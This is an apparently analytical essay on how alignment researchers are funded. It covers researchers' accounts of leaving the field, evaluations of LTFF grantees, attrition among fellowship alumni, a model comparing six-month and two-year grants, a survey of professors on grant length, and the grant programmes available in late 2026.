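*I'm leaving AI alignment* (rmoehn, 2020) is one of the fullest public accounts of leaving. Rmoehn had spent four years trying to become an alignment researcher. Paul Christiano funded him for nine months between January 2019 and January 2020. He then applied to the LTFF and to the EA Foundation Fund, a similar grantmaker, and both rejected him. He knew of no other promising funder, and of no alignment organisation that would hire someone to work remotely from southern Japan.

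He had settled on $5,000 a month, which he thought would sound like a lot to a student and not much to a software developer. That had to cover his social insurance, time off to do his accounts, and savings for periods without income. A training camp in Toronto had accepted him and chosen his research proposal for one of its teams, but he couldn't find the money to support himself during the camp, from March to May 2020.

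He didn't blame the funders for any of this, and said they had treated him well. His results weren't obviously good enough to persuade Christiano to continue, and he hadn't built strong relationships with people who could vouch for him to the funds. He knew less mathematics and machine learning than most young researchers in the field, and had wasted some of his time. He also enjoyed software more, because he could tell when a program worked but always doubted whether his research was useful.

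Two weeks later he commented that he now thought his biggest strategic mistake had been to aim for results and a job from the beginning. If he had spent 2016 to 2018 learning the basics of machine learning, he would have produced results faster once he had funding, and might have kept the funding. By December 2020 he was less sure, and thought the trouble might have been moving from one area to another. The pressure he described came from trying to impress possible employers and began long before his grant, so a renewal date can't have caused it.

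His account is weak evidence about gaps in pay, because funders had already turned him down when he decided to leave. The refusals determined when he left, but he says his reasons had been building up for years, and the funders may have been right to refuse him.

Hepburn's second-hand reports are more directly about delays. After AI Safety Support closed, several people told Hepburn about their dealings with funders. Some had received money a couple of times but found the process so unpleasant that they didn't reapply, and left their project or the field. At least one had drafted a post about it but didn't feel comfortable publishing it. Hepburn also described someone who worked for a year on a grant, reapplied and was rejected by a different manager, and summed up the feeling as "I got fired by someone I have never met".

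Hepburn gave no numbers, and recognised that the closure had prompted many more conversations with unhappy people than before. Satisfied grantees had no reason to get in touch. But people who gave up on the fund were probably less likely to fill in the feedback form. Most worryingly, the fund's records would miss these departures. Someone who decides not to reapply never receives a refusal, so a renewal rate calculated from applications would leave them out. While waiting for the LTFF, Hepburn also decided not to apply again, even if that grant came through.

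### The first grantees, two years on

One outsider, Sempere (2021), checked on LTFF grantees in *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees*. He looked at the November 2018 and April 2019 rounds, so that every grantee had had at least two years to produce something. He searched Google, LessWrong and the EA Forum for each one and judged how the project had gone compared with what he would have expected. He excluded five grants worth $195,000 because of possible conflicts of interest, leaving 23 grants.

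| Outcome | Grants | Money |
|---|---|---|
| More successful than expected | 6 | $178,500 |
| As successful as expected | 5 | $147,250 |
| Not as successful as hoped | 3 | $80,000 |
| Not successful | 3 | $110,000 |
| Very little information | 6 | $287,900 |
| Total | 23 | $803,650 |

Sempere described this as a success rate of 30 to 40%, without showing the calculation. Eleven of the 23 grants (48%), which received 41% of the money, did at least as well as expected. Among the 17 grants he could judge, the share is 65%. If all six unclear grants had gone well, the share would be 74% of all 23. The uncertainty comes mostly from those six, which received more money than any other group.

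At first he took a lack of information as a sign of failure. When he followed up on some of these grantees, he found they had produced work that was unpublished, hard to find or hard for an outsider to judge. A fund manager who searched the same way before a renewal would have underrated the same people.

Sempere also noticed that grantees who had already done the kind of work they applied to do seemed to do much better. That fits the careers of Wentworth and Flint. Sempere saw a pattern in which people work for free, show that they can do the work and get paid later, and he noted that it has drawbacks as well as benefits.

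His evaluation contains little about alignment researchers themselves. The two cases he published in detail are Robert Miles, who makes videos about alignment, and a community centre in Moscow. He kept the others private because a speculative bad review could hurt someone who had taken a reasonable risk. He also measured whether projects succeeded, which doesn't show whether the grantees stayed in the field.

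### Churn and attrition

Figures on where people end up come mainly from training programmes. MATS surveyed its alumni in the third quarter of 2025 and received 123 replies. According to an unsigned analysis of the survey, respondents were mostly engaged and successful, so the results are an upper bound. The analysis gives different numbers in its text and its table for how many respondents work in AI safety, so its percentages are best not used.

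In a call for applications to its ninth programme, MATS reported that 80% of its pre-2025 alumni were working on AI safety or security. More than 200 of its alumni were at AI companies, government institutes and research nonprofits, and 10% of the pre-2025 group had co-founded organisations that were still active. An outside count gave a similar result, though MATS had reason to present its figures well when recruiting.

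Christopher Clay collected 647 LinkedIn profiles of past participants in nine programmes, including MATS, for *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*. The sample leaves out people who never mentioned their programme on LinkedIn. About 80% of the people in the sample still seemed to be working in AI safety, though Clay described this figure as only a rough indication. He extracted the data with AI tools and judged by eye who counted as working in AI safety, and several readers were surprised that the share was so high.

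Clay also found that 72 people, or 11.1%, went on to another programme after finishing one. The share was 6.9% for MATS and 20.2% for ERA, a British fellowship. He considered this inefficient because all nine programmes were supposed to lead directly to a job. A commenter replied that some people may need three months with a mentor to change career and others six. Likewise, a second or third stipend may mean that a researcher needs more time to find a post, or that they won't find one.

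When an independent researcher joins an institute or a company's safety team, the move counts as churn, but it is often what the funder wanted, as Thomas Larsen's advice to Joseph Bloom suggests. On this view, a researcher who leaves grant funding for such a job after a year has succeeded, and a fund with few renewals may be doing well.

Other moves are harder to classify. Clay estimated that about 4.5% of the people in his data, or around 30, worked at leading AI companies outside the safety teams. If none of them are among the 80%, they make up more than a fifth of those who left. Some people in the field would consider this worse than leaving for unrelated work, because these people may be helping to build the systems that alignment researchers worry about. In early 2023 one commenter worried that scarce independent funding would push people into AI companies even when that wasn't their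 best option.

Working independently for a long time can also make it harder to leave. A researcher at an alignment organisation argued in the same discussion that a couple of years of independent work with little output looks poor on a CV, whereas even a mediocre doctorate ends with a title. Another person had spent nine months building skills and several more on independent research, and had come close to getting jobs at London organisations without receiving an offer. Some people may therefore stay on grants because they have become less employable, and a fund that counted them as retained would misread their position.

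Accounts of leaving can understate how many people leave the field completely. After announcing his departure, rmoehn coordinated the application process for a later AI Safety Camp. A line added later to the LessWrong copy of *I'm leaving AI alignment* mentions "projects we're sponsoring" and points to Ashgro in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2025 recommendations. When AI Safety Support closed, a commenter said that Hepburn's new project was Ashgro. Both people had stopped doing what their grants paid for but seem to have kept helping others in the field. People who leave completely have less reason to write about it on a forum for alignment researchers.

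These alumni figures don't measure attrition among independent researchers. Programmes choose their fellows from many applicants and give them mentors, and many alumni go straight into jobs. The LTFF's stipend holders included some of the same people, but also others who had never found a mentor or a job. In 2023 a fund manager said informal checks suggested that the fund's training grants were often useful. The manager added that the fund was working on proper evaluations, ideally with outsiders, and hoped to share results within months. No published study appears to have tracked the stipend holders for several years to see who was still in the field.

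Such a study would also need a comparison group, since some people would have left whatever the fund did. The fund's history offers two. When managers raised the bar at the end of 2022, they began refusing applications like those they had funded a few months earlier, and researchers could use the managers' scores to match the two sets of applicants. The hold in 2023 then delayed money for some approved applicants but not others. Those on hold had lower scores, so a fair comparison would have to stay close to the cut-off, where there may be only a few dozen people. Whoever keeps the fund's old files could find these people and ask what they did next.

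## The case for short grants, and other ways to pay

Longer grants are the obvious remedy for renewal pressure. One member of the effective altruism movement proposed grants of two to five years, after hearing that even people with strong track records had to apply for money every year. Applicants would write fewer applications, funders would read fewer, and grantees could plan further ahead. The proposer thought the biggest benefit would be security, which people value more as they get older, especially if they want children. Grantmakers might overlook this because most of them have fairly permanent jobs.

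The proposer also argued that promising several years' pay to someone with a proven record would waste little money. Some grantees had never been turned down and would probably return any money they didn't need, yet they still had to apply every year.

An alignment researcher gave another argument for longer support. The researcher thought a first grant was fairly easy to get, but that nobody had a plan for what came after it, apart from a job at one of the big labs. Funding a one-year project makes sense if the person can then return to their old career. But many people need at least a year of study before they can do such a project well, and after two years away they may not be able to return.

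### Objections to longer grants

Small funds often have only about a year's money to give. The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) and Manifund raised donations to spend over the next year or so, and donors complained if the funds seemed to hold money for longer. During the 2023 shortage, any two-year promise from the LTFF would have depended on donations that hadn't arrived. Zhang and colleagues also expected the fund's bar for grants to vary more. A grant that clears a low bar this year might not clear next year's, which is a reason to keep commitments short. The fund could still have promised a second year conditional on enough donations coming in, or tried to persuade donors to let it build a reserve.

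A funder that gives one senior person $300,000 for three years also can't use the second and third years' money for a better candidate who turns up in the meantime. The participant who made this point also suspected that security makes people less productive, citing government employees, tenured professors and staff at big technology companies.

A former grantee disagreed, citing research suggesting that job insecurity harms productivity and health. Insecurity was a major reason this person had moved away from grants. They added that short grants exclude people too, because parents, people with large mortgages and those with safer options may never apply.

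Short grants make it easier to change direction. Someone who applies every year can propose a new project without extra work, whereas someone in the first year of a three-year grant would have to abandon or renegotiate the grant. One participant thought that more people would switch projects under one-year grants and that the switches might well be improvements. But people can also switch too readily, for instance when a prominent figure gets excited about a new topic, and the participant wasn't sure how compelling the argument was. Another participant replied that one-year funding was acceptable for people early in their careers, who change projects more and need less security, but found it hard to justify for those with a significant track record.

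The former grantee suggested a compromise, a longer grant that either side could end with some notice, as in many jobs.

### Twenty-four starts or six long grants

The strength of the displacement argument depends on how many first grants are worth extending. Suppose six months' pay is $40,000, slightly more than the LTFF's median. Then $960,000 pays for 24 people for six months each, or six people for two years each. A funder that pays for all 24 has nothing left to extend the good grants. It is fairer to compare the two-year grants with a funder that starts fewer than 24 people and keeps enough money to pay some of them for another eighteen months.

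Call a person worth extending if a funder fully informed about their work would want to pay them for the full two years. Let p be the share of first-grant recipients who are worth extending, and s the share of those people whom the funder recognises and extends after six months. If the funder makes n first grants and extends only people worth extending, it spends 40,000n on the first six months and 120,000nps on extensions. The budget therefore allows n = 24/(1 + 3ps) first grants, and nps people worth extending get two years of funding. Six two-year grants without a trial period reach 6p such people.

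The table shows how many people worth extending get two years' pay under each approach. The last column uses s = 0.40, the chance of renewal for someone on a slow project in the renewal-date model.

| Share worth extending (p) | Two-year grants | Six months first, perfect review | Six months first, review recognises 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.6 | 1.8 | 0.9 |
| 25% | 1.5 | 3.4 | 1.8 |
| 50% | 3.0 | 4.8 | 3.0 |
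| 75% | 4.5 | 5.5 | 3.8 |
| 100% | 6.0 | 6.0 | 4.4 |

If the funder's review is perfect, starting with a six-month grant never does worse than a two-year grant. If the review is imperfect, the two approaches do equally well when p = (4s − 1)/(3s), where p is the share of first grants worth extending and s is the chance that the funder renews a grant worth extending. In the model, s is 0.67 for people on quick projects, so short grants do better unless more than 84% of first grants are worth extending. For people on slow projects, the threshold is 50%. If the funder recognises a quarter or fewer of the people worth extending, two-year grants do better however many first grants are worth extending.

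Funders also extend some people they shouldn't, which wastes far more money than a bad first grant. If the review extends 40% of the people worth extending and 20% of the others, two-year grants do better at every value of p, because the review isn't selective enough to repay the cost of a trial for everyone.

Short grants also take more of the funder's time. In the 50% row, the funder with the weak review makes 15 first grants and has to evaluate all 15 people again six months later. At Ozzie Gooen's estimate of ten hours an evaluation, this takes 300 hours, not counting rejected applications. In the same time, the funder could spend 50 hours on each of six two-year grants, and would probably choose better people.

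The right value of p depends on who is applying. One participant in a discussion of grant-funded careers said a short trial could be worth funding even if the person had only a 20% chance of being amazing. With p at 0.2, six two-year grants reach 1.2 people worth extending, while starting with six-month grants reaches 3.0 with a perfect review or 1.5 with the weak one. Short grants therefore suit newcomers whom the funder barely knows. Sempere judged that about half of the early LTFF grants he checked had done at least as well as expected. If about half of all grantees were worth extending, which is a big assumption to draw from his figures, the two approaches would do equally well for people on slow projects.

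For someone like John Wentworth after several successful grants, p is close to 1. A six-month grant then gives the funder hardly any information and adds the risk of wrongly refusing the next one.

The calculation leaves out the work of people who get only six months of funding, some of whom find a job or learn that research doesn't suit them, so it makes short grants look worse than they are. It also assumes that the same people would apply for either kind of grant, which makes long grants look worse than they are if the insecurity of short ones keeps good people away.

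### What professors said about longer grants

In *Money, Time, and Grant Design* (2023), the economists Myers and Tham tested how grant length affects researchers' plans. They surveyed professors at about 150 of the American universities with the most research funding. They emailed 131,672 people between October 2022 and March 2023, and analysed the answers of 4,175 professors who did at least some research.

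They asked each professor to imagine suddenly receiving a grant they could spend on any research project. A computer randomly set the amount between $100,000 and $2 million and the length between two and ten years. The professors then picked the two most important changes the grant would let them make from a list of five: pursuing riskier projects, working faster, moving away from their current work, expanding ongoing projects, and improving accuracy. Because the grants were assigned at random, differences in the answers can't come from bold researchers seeking out long grants, as they might in Azoulay and colleagues' comparison of biologists.

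On average, 36% of professors chose speed, and doubling the length of the grant lowered that share by about 4 percentage points. Across the whole sample, length had no clear effect on choosing riskier projects. But doubling it raised tenured professors' interest in risky projects by about 7 percentage points more than it did for professors without tenure, and Myers and Tham concluded that longer grants encourage risk-taking only among the tenured. They suggested that professors without tenure may face performance reviews on a timescale that makes a somewhat longer grant irrelevant.

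They considered all these effects small. Funders rarely change the size or length of a grant by more than 15 to 30%, which would shift the share of respondents choosing any strategy by only one or two percentage points. Moving an independent researcher from six months to two years would be a far bigger change, but the survey included no grant shorter than two years, so we can't estimate the effect from its results.

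The survey is also limited because it relied on what professors thought they would do, with no money at stake. Only about 3% of the people contacted completed it, although the respondents' funding and publication records were similar to those of the wider population.

In a separate question, Myers and Tham described a short grant and asked how much money a longer one would need to offer to be equally attractive. For a grant of about $780,000, the average professor would give up roughly $57,000 for an extra year. A given percentage increase in money mattered three to four times as much as the same percentage increase in time.

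Independent researchers might well answer differently. A professor normally keeps a salary when a grant ends, and uses much of the grant to pay other people and buy equipment. The question also treated a grant's total and its length separately, but an independent researcher who gets a two-year stipend instead of a six-month one usually gets about four times as much money. The theory behind the survey predicts that people who dislike risk or have trouble finding other funding, as many independent researchers do, will care more about time. It also predicts that people who pay themselves from the grant, as nearly all independent researchers do, will care more about money.

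The finding about tenure is harder to apply to independent researchers. They have no secure job, so they may resemble the professors whom longer grants didn't make bolder. But a longer grant doesn't postpone an untenured professor's tenure decision, while an independent researcher with two years' pay faces no such decision until the money is nearly gone. The grant therefore provides much of the security that a job would. It seems reasonable to expect longer grants to make independent researchers hurry less, but it is unclear whether they would also take more risks.

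Myers and Tham thought that a grant's design probably affects who applies more than how recipients work. If this holds for alignment, longer stipends might mainly attract people with families and secure careers, rather than make current grantees more adventurous.

### Other ways to pay

A funder could choose a few people and drop renewals altogether. *Alignment Fellowship* proposed paying about three people for two years to work on whatever they saw fit, explicitly to free them from having to keep their work legible. Anyone could nominate anyone, and members of the Alignment Forum would vote. The proposal was modeled on the Thiel Fellowship, through which the investor Peter Thiel gave young people $200,000 each.

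Several readers objected that this would turn funding into a popularity contest. The three winners would be free for two years, but everyone who hoped to win would have a reason to campaign and to post whatever earned votes. The pressure would come at selection instead of renewal, and would affect many more people.

One reader suggested asking about ten wise and knowledgeable people to nominate candidates, keeping the nominators' names secret even from each other so that candidates could hardly court them. The donor would make the final choice, which the reader didn't feel able to do beyond a "vibe-check". Another reader wanted people to bet on which proposals a busy expert would like best, so that the expert only had to check the favourites. A critic replied that this would copy the expert's blind spots and punish anyone who explored them.

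A third suggestion was to have a few respected researchers rate others, then weight each person's ratings by that person's own score. A newcomer could gain a lot of influence by impressing one well-known person, without being popular. This might help someone with an odd idea more than a vote would, but it still favours people with contacts.

Readers also advised paying more people smaller amounts. One, who had made several such grants, thought $75,000 a year would give most of the benefit, and that even $20,000 to $25,000 a year for three years would relieve many people of a great worry. Three fellowships at $200,000 cost $600,000, which would also pay four people $75,000 a year for two years, or eight people $25,000 a year for three. The smallest stipend wouldn't cover living costs in an expensive city, but someone who has it can survive a refusal from another funder. The same donor gave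 one example of a success, a $12,000 grant for about a year of study by a mathematician who went on to find "glitch tokens", strings of text that make language models behave strangely.

A manager who talks to a salaried theorist every week has a fair idea of how hard they are working, and so can tolerate failure, as in Gross and Bergstrom's model, while a fund that reads an application every six months can't. But jobs usually come with a set role and research agenda. One person wondered whether an organisation should offer a kind of tenure to people who wanted to run their own projects.

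Ryan Kidd of MATS gave $25,000 to PIBBSS, which brings researchers from other sciences into AI safety and supports work that may not prove useful for a long time. In *Why I funded PIBBSS*, he wrote that he wanted the field to have more "Connectors", who link exploratory theory with experiments and sometimes start whole new lines of research. He thought they ideally needed 12 to 24 months to develop, while MATS offered ten weeks and an optional four-month extension. He also said there was little demand for them on the job market. The people whom short grants serve worst may therefore also find it hardest to get a salaried job.

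An organisation like PIBBSS also has to raise money, so it too faces pressure to show legible results. Kidd wrote that the main funders had moved towards applied research, and he worried that PIBBSS was drifting towards mainstream interpretability, which might bring in more funding. Nora Ammann, who had recently stepped down as leader of PIBBSS, gave a different reason for the change. She hadn't been entirely happy with the programme's concrete results after two years, and had seen many interesting theories come to nothing because the researchers had no way to test them.

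Ammann wanted PIBBSS to take ideas at their earliest stage and develop them until the researchers had some evidence to show others. Researchers would still have to produce legible work eventually, but they would have help. Much would depend on the taste of the people in charge. When a commenter asked whether PIBBSS would admit someone like Darwin or Shannon, its research director, Lucas Teixeira, said it would. But he added that one of its two programmes, in which his team supported the researchers, followed that team's research tastes more closely than the other did.

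A tapering final grant would keep renewals but make refusal less painful. American employees can usually claim unemployment insurance when they lose their jobs, but contractors normally can't. Suppose the funder gives everyone it refuses three more months at half pay, or $10,000 at the rate used above. In the renewal model, choosing the slow project lowers the chance of getting the next $40,000 from 0.67 to 0.40, an average loss of $10,800. With the taper, a refusal costs the researcher $30,000 instead of $40,000, so the average loss falls by a quarter to $8,100. If the funder refuses half its grantees, the taper adds $5,000 to the average cost of a grant, and $960,000 pays for 21 starts instead of 24.

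The taper would give the researcher time to look for a job, but it would not make the slow project more likely to get funded. If it started automatically whenever a decision was late, it would also cover part of the gap in pay.

Retroactive payment, which Chris Leong tried to get for his post, removes the deadline. The researcher still has to persuade a buyer that the result is worth paying for, and needs money to live on in the meantime. If a theory takes eighteen months at $80,000 a year and one attempt in three succeeds, the reward has to be at least $360,000 to cover all three attempts. Few researchers could take that gamble without an investor, so retroactive payment seems better suited to topping up a stipend than replacing one.

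### What funders offered in late 2026

EA Funds designed the LTFF's replacement, the Transformative AI Fund, for early-stage projects. The new fund's grants are typically below $150,000, and it expects grants above $300,000 to be rare. It describes its funding as tolerant of failure and practises hits-based giving, as the LTFF did. A grant of $150,000 would support one person for nearly two years at $80,000 a year, so a long stipend would fit within the fund's usual limits.

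The Transformative AI Fund mainly aims to help people start organisations. EA Funds argues that the field already has plenty of courses, fellowships and grants to develop people, but much less support for founders. It thinks only organisations that can hire people will be able to use the new money from AI companies. The fund launched with about $1 million, enough for 25 six-month stipends of $40,000 or about six grants of $150,000, and hoped to raise several times more.

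Lightcone Commons expected to distribute $15 million to $25 million in the first of its quarterly rounds. Jaan Tallinn offered $10 million if others matched it, Dustin Moskovitz offered about $5 million, and the LTFF and the AI Risk Mitigation Fund offered about $2 million each. Lightcone Commons offers individuals a nonprofit sponsor if their work counts as charitable (*Apply for funding*).

The funders have since decided the first round's grants, according to Lightcone Commons' *An end-to-end platform for ambitious philanthropy*. Anyone who missed that round's 23 August deadline can expect an answer around 23 January 2027, and the funders then have up to two months to pay. A researcher who applied on 24 August could therefore wait seven months for the money, longer than a six-month grant lasts. Applicants at least know the dates in advance, as JJ Hepburn wanted after AI Safety Support closed.

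Two features of the platform reduce the harm from long waits. Applicants can edit their applications after submitting, so a researcher can apply early and add results later. The platform also lets funders give chosen people a budget for immediate grants between rounds. If the next round funds the project, it pays back the person who made the early grant.

The platform may also suit unusual projects, because no funder can block another's grant and a project needs only one funder who wants it. But Zvi (2026), an evaluator in the first round, warned in *Introducing Lightcone Commons* that new donors left to themselves tend to give to "legible, safe choices" and miss small and weird opportunities. He had just helped evaluate more than 200 applications for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, where each evaluator was supposed to spend about 30 hours, or about nine minutes per application. He spent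 well over 30 hours. On the new platform, evaluators can skip applications outside their interests, which will give them more time for the rest, but a theorist in an obscure area will need to find an evaluator who already cares about it.

The evaluators' pay also favours large grants. They receive 2% of the money given on their recommendation, which is $800 for a $40,000 stipend and $20,000 for a $1 million grant to an organisation. Evaluating the organisation is unlikely to take 25 times as long. Many evaluators surely care about more than the fee, and funders can choose ones who look for small grants, but evaluators have little financial reason to look for them.

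Coefficient Giving's *Project Tailwind* is a call for founders to launch ambitious AI safety initiatives, especially on problems nobody has taken responsibility for. A researcher who wants to work alone on a theory would fit better in the funder's career programme, which is meant to lead people into jobs.

Britain's AI Security Institute runs the Alignment Project with several partners and has put the total funding available at £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI. The project received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries for its first round, shortlisted 101 and announced 60 grantees. The number of institutions suggests that many applicants already had an employer. If so, the project is more a source of extra money for salaried researchers than a living for independent ones.

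Funders still make small grants. Manifund's *Where regrantors give* lists 331 grants worth $5.1 million, made by 22 people with their own budgets. The average is about $15,400, which would pay one person for a little over two months at $80,000 a year.

The Transformative AI Fund, Lightcone Commons and Manifund all accept individuals, but none seems to have made longer stipends its standard offer. The largest change is that more of the money is meant for organisations. Many independent researchers would gain from this, since a lot of them were looking for a job anyway and new organisations will need staff. Theorists whose work is slow would gain only if someone founds an organisation that wants their work and finds donors willing to wait for it.
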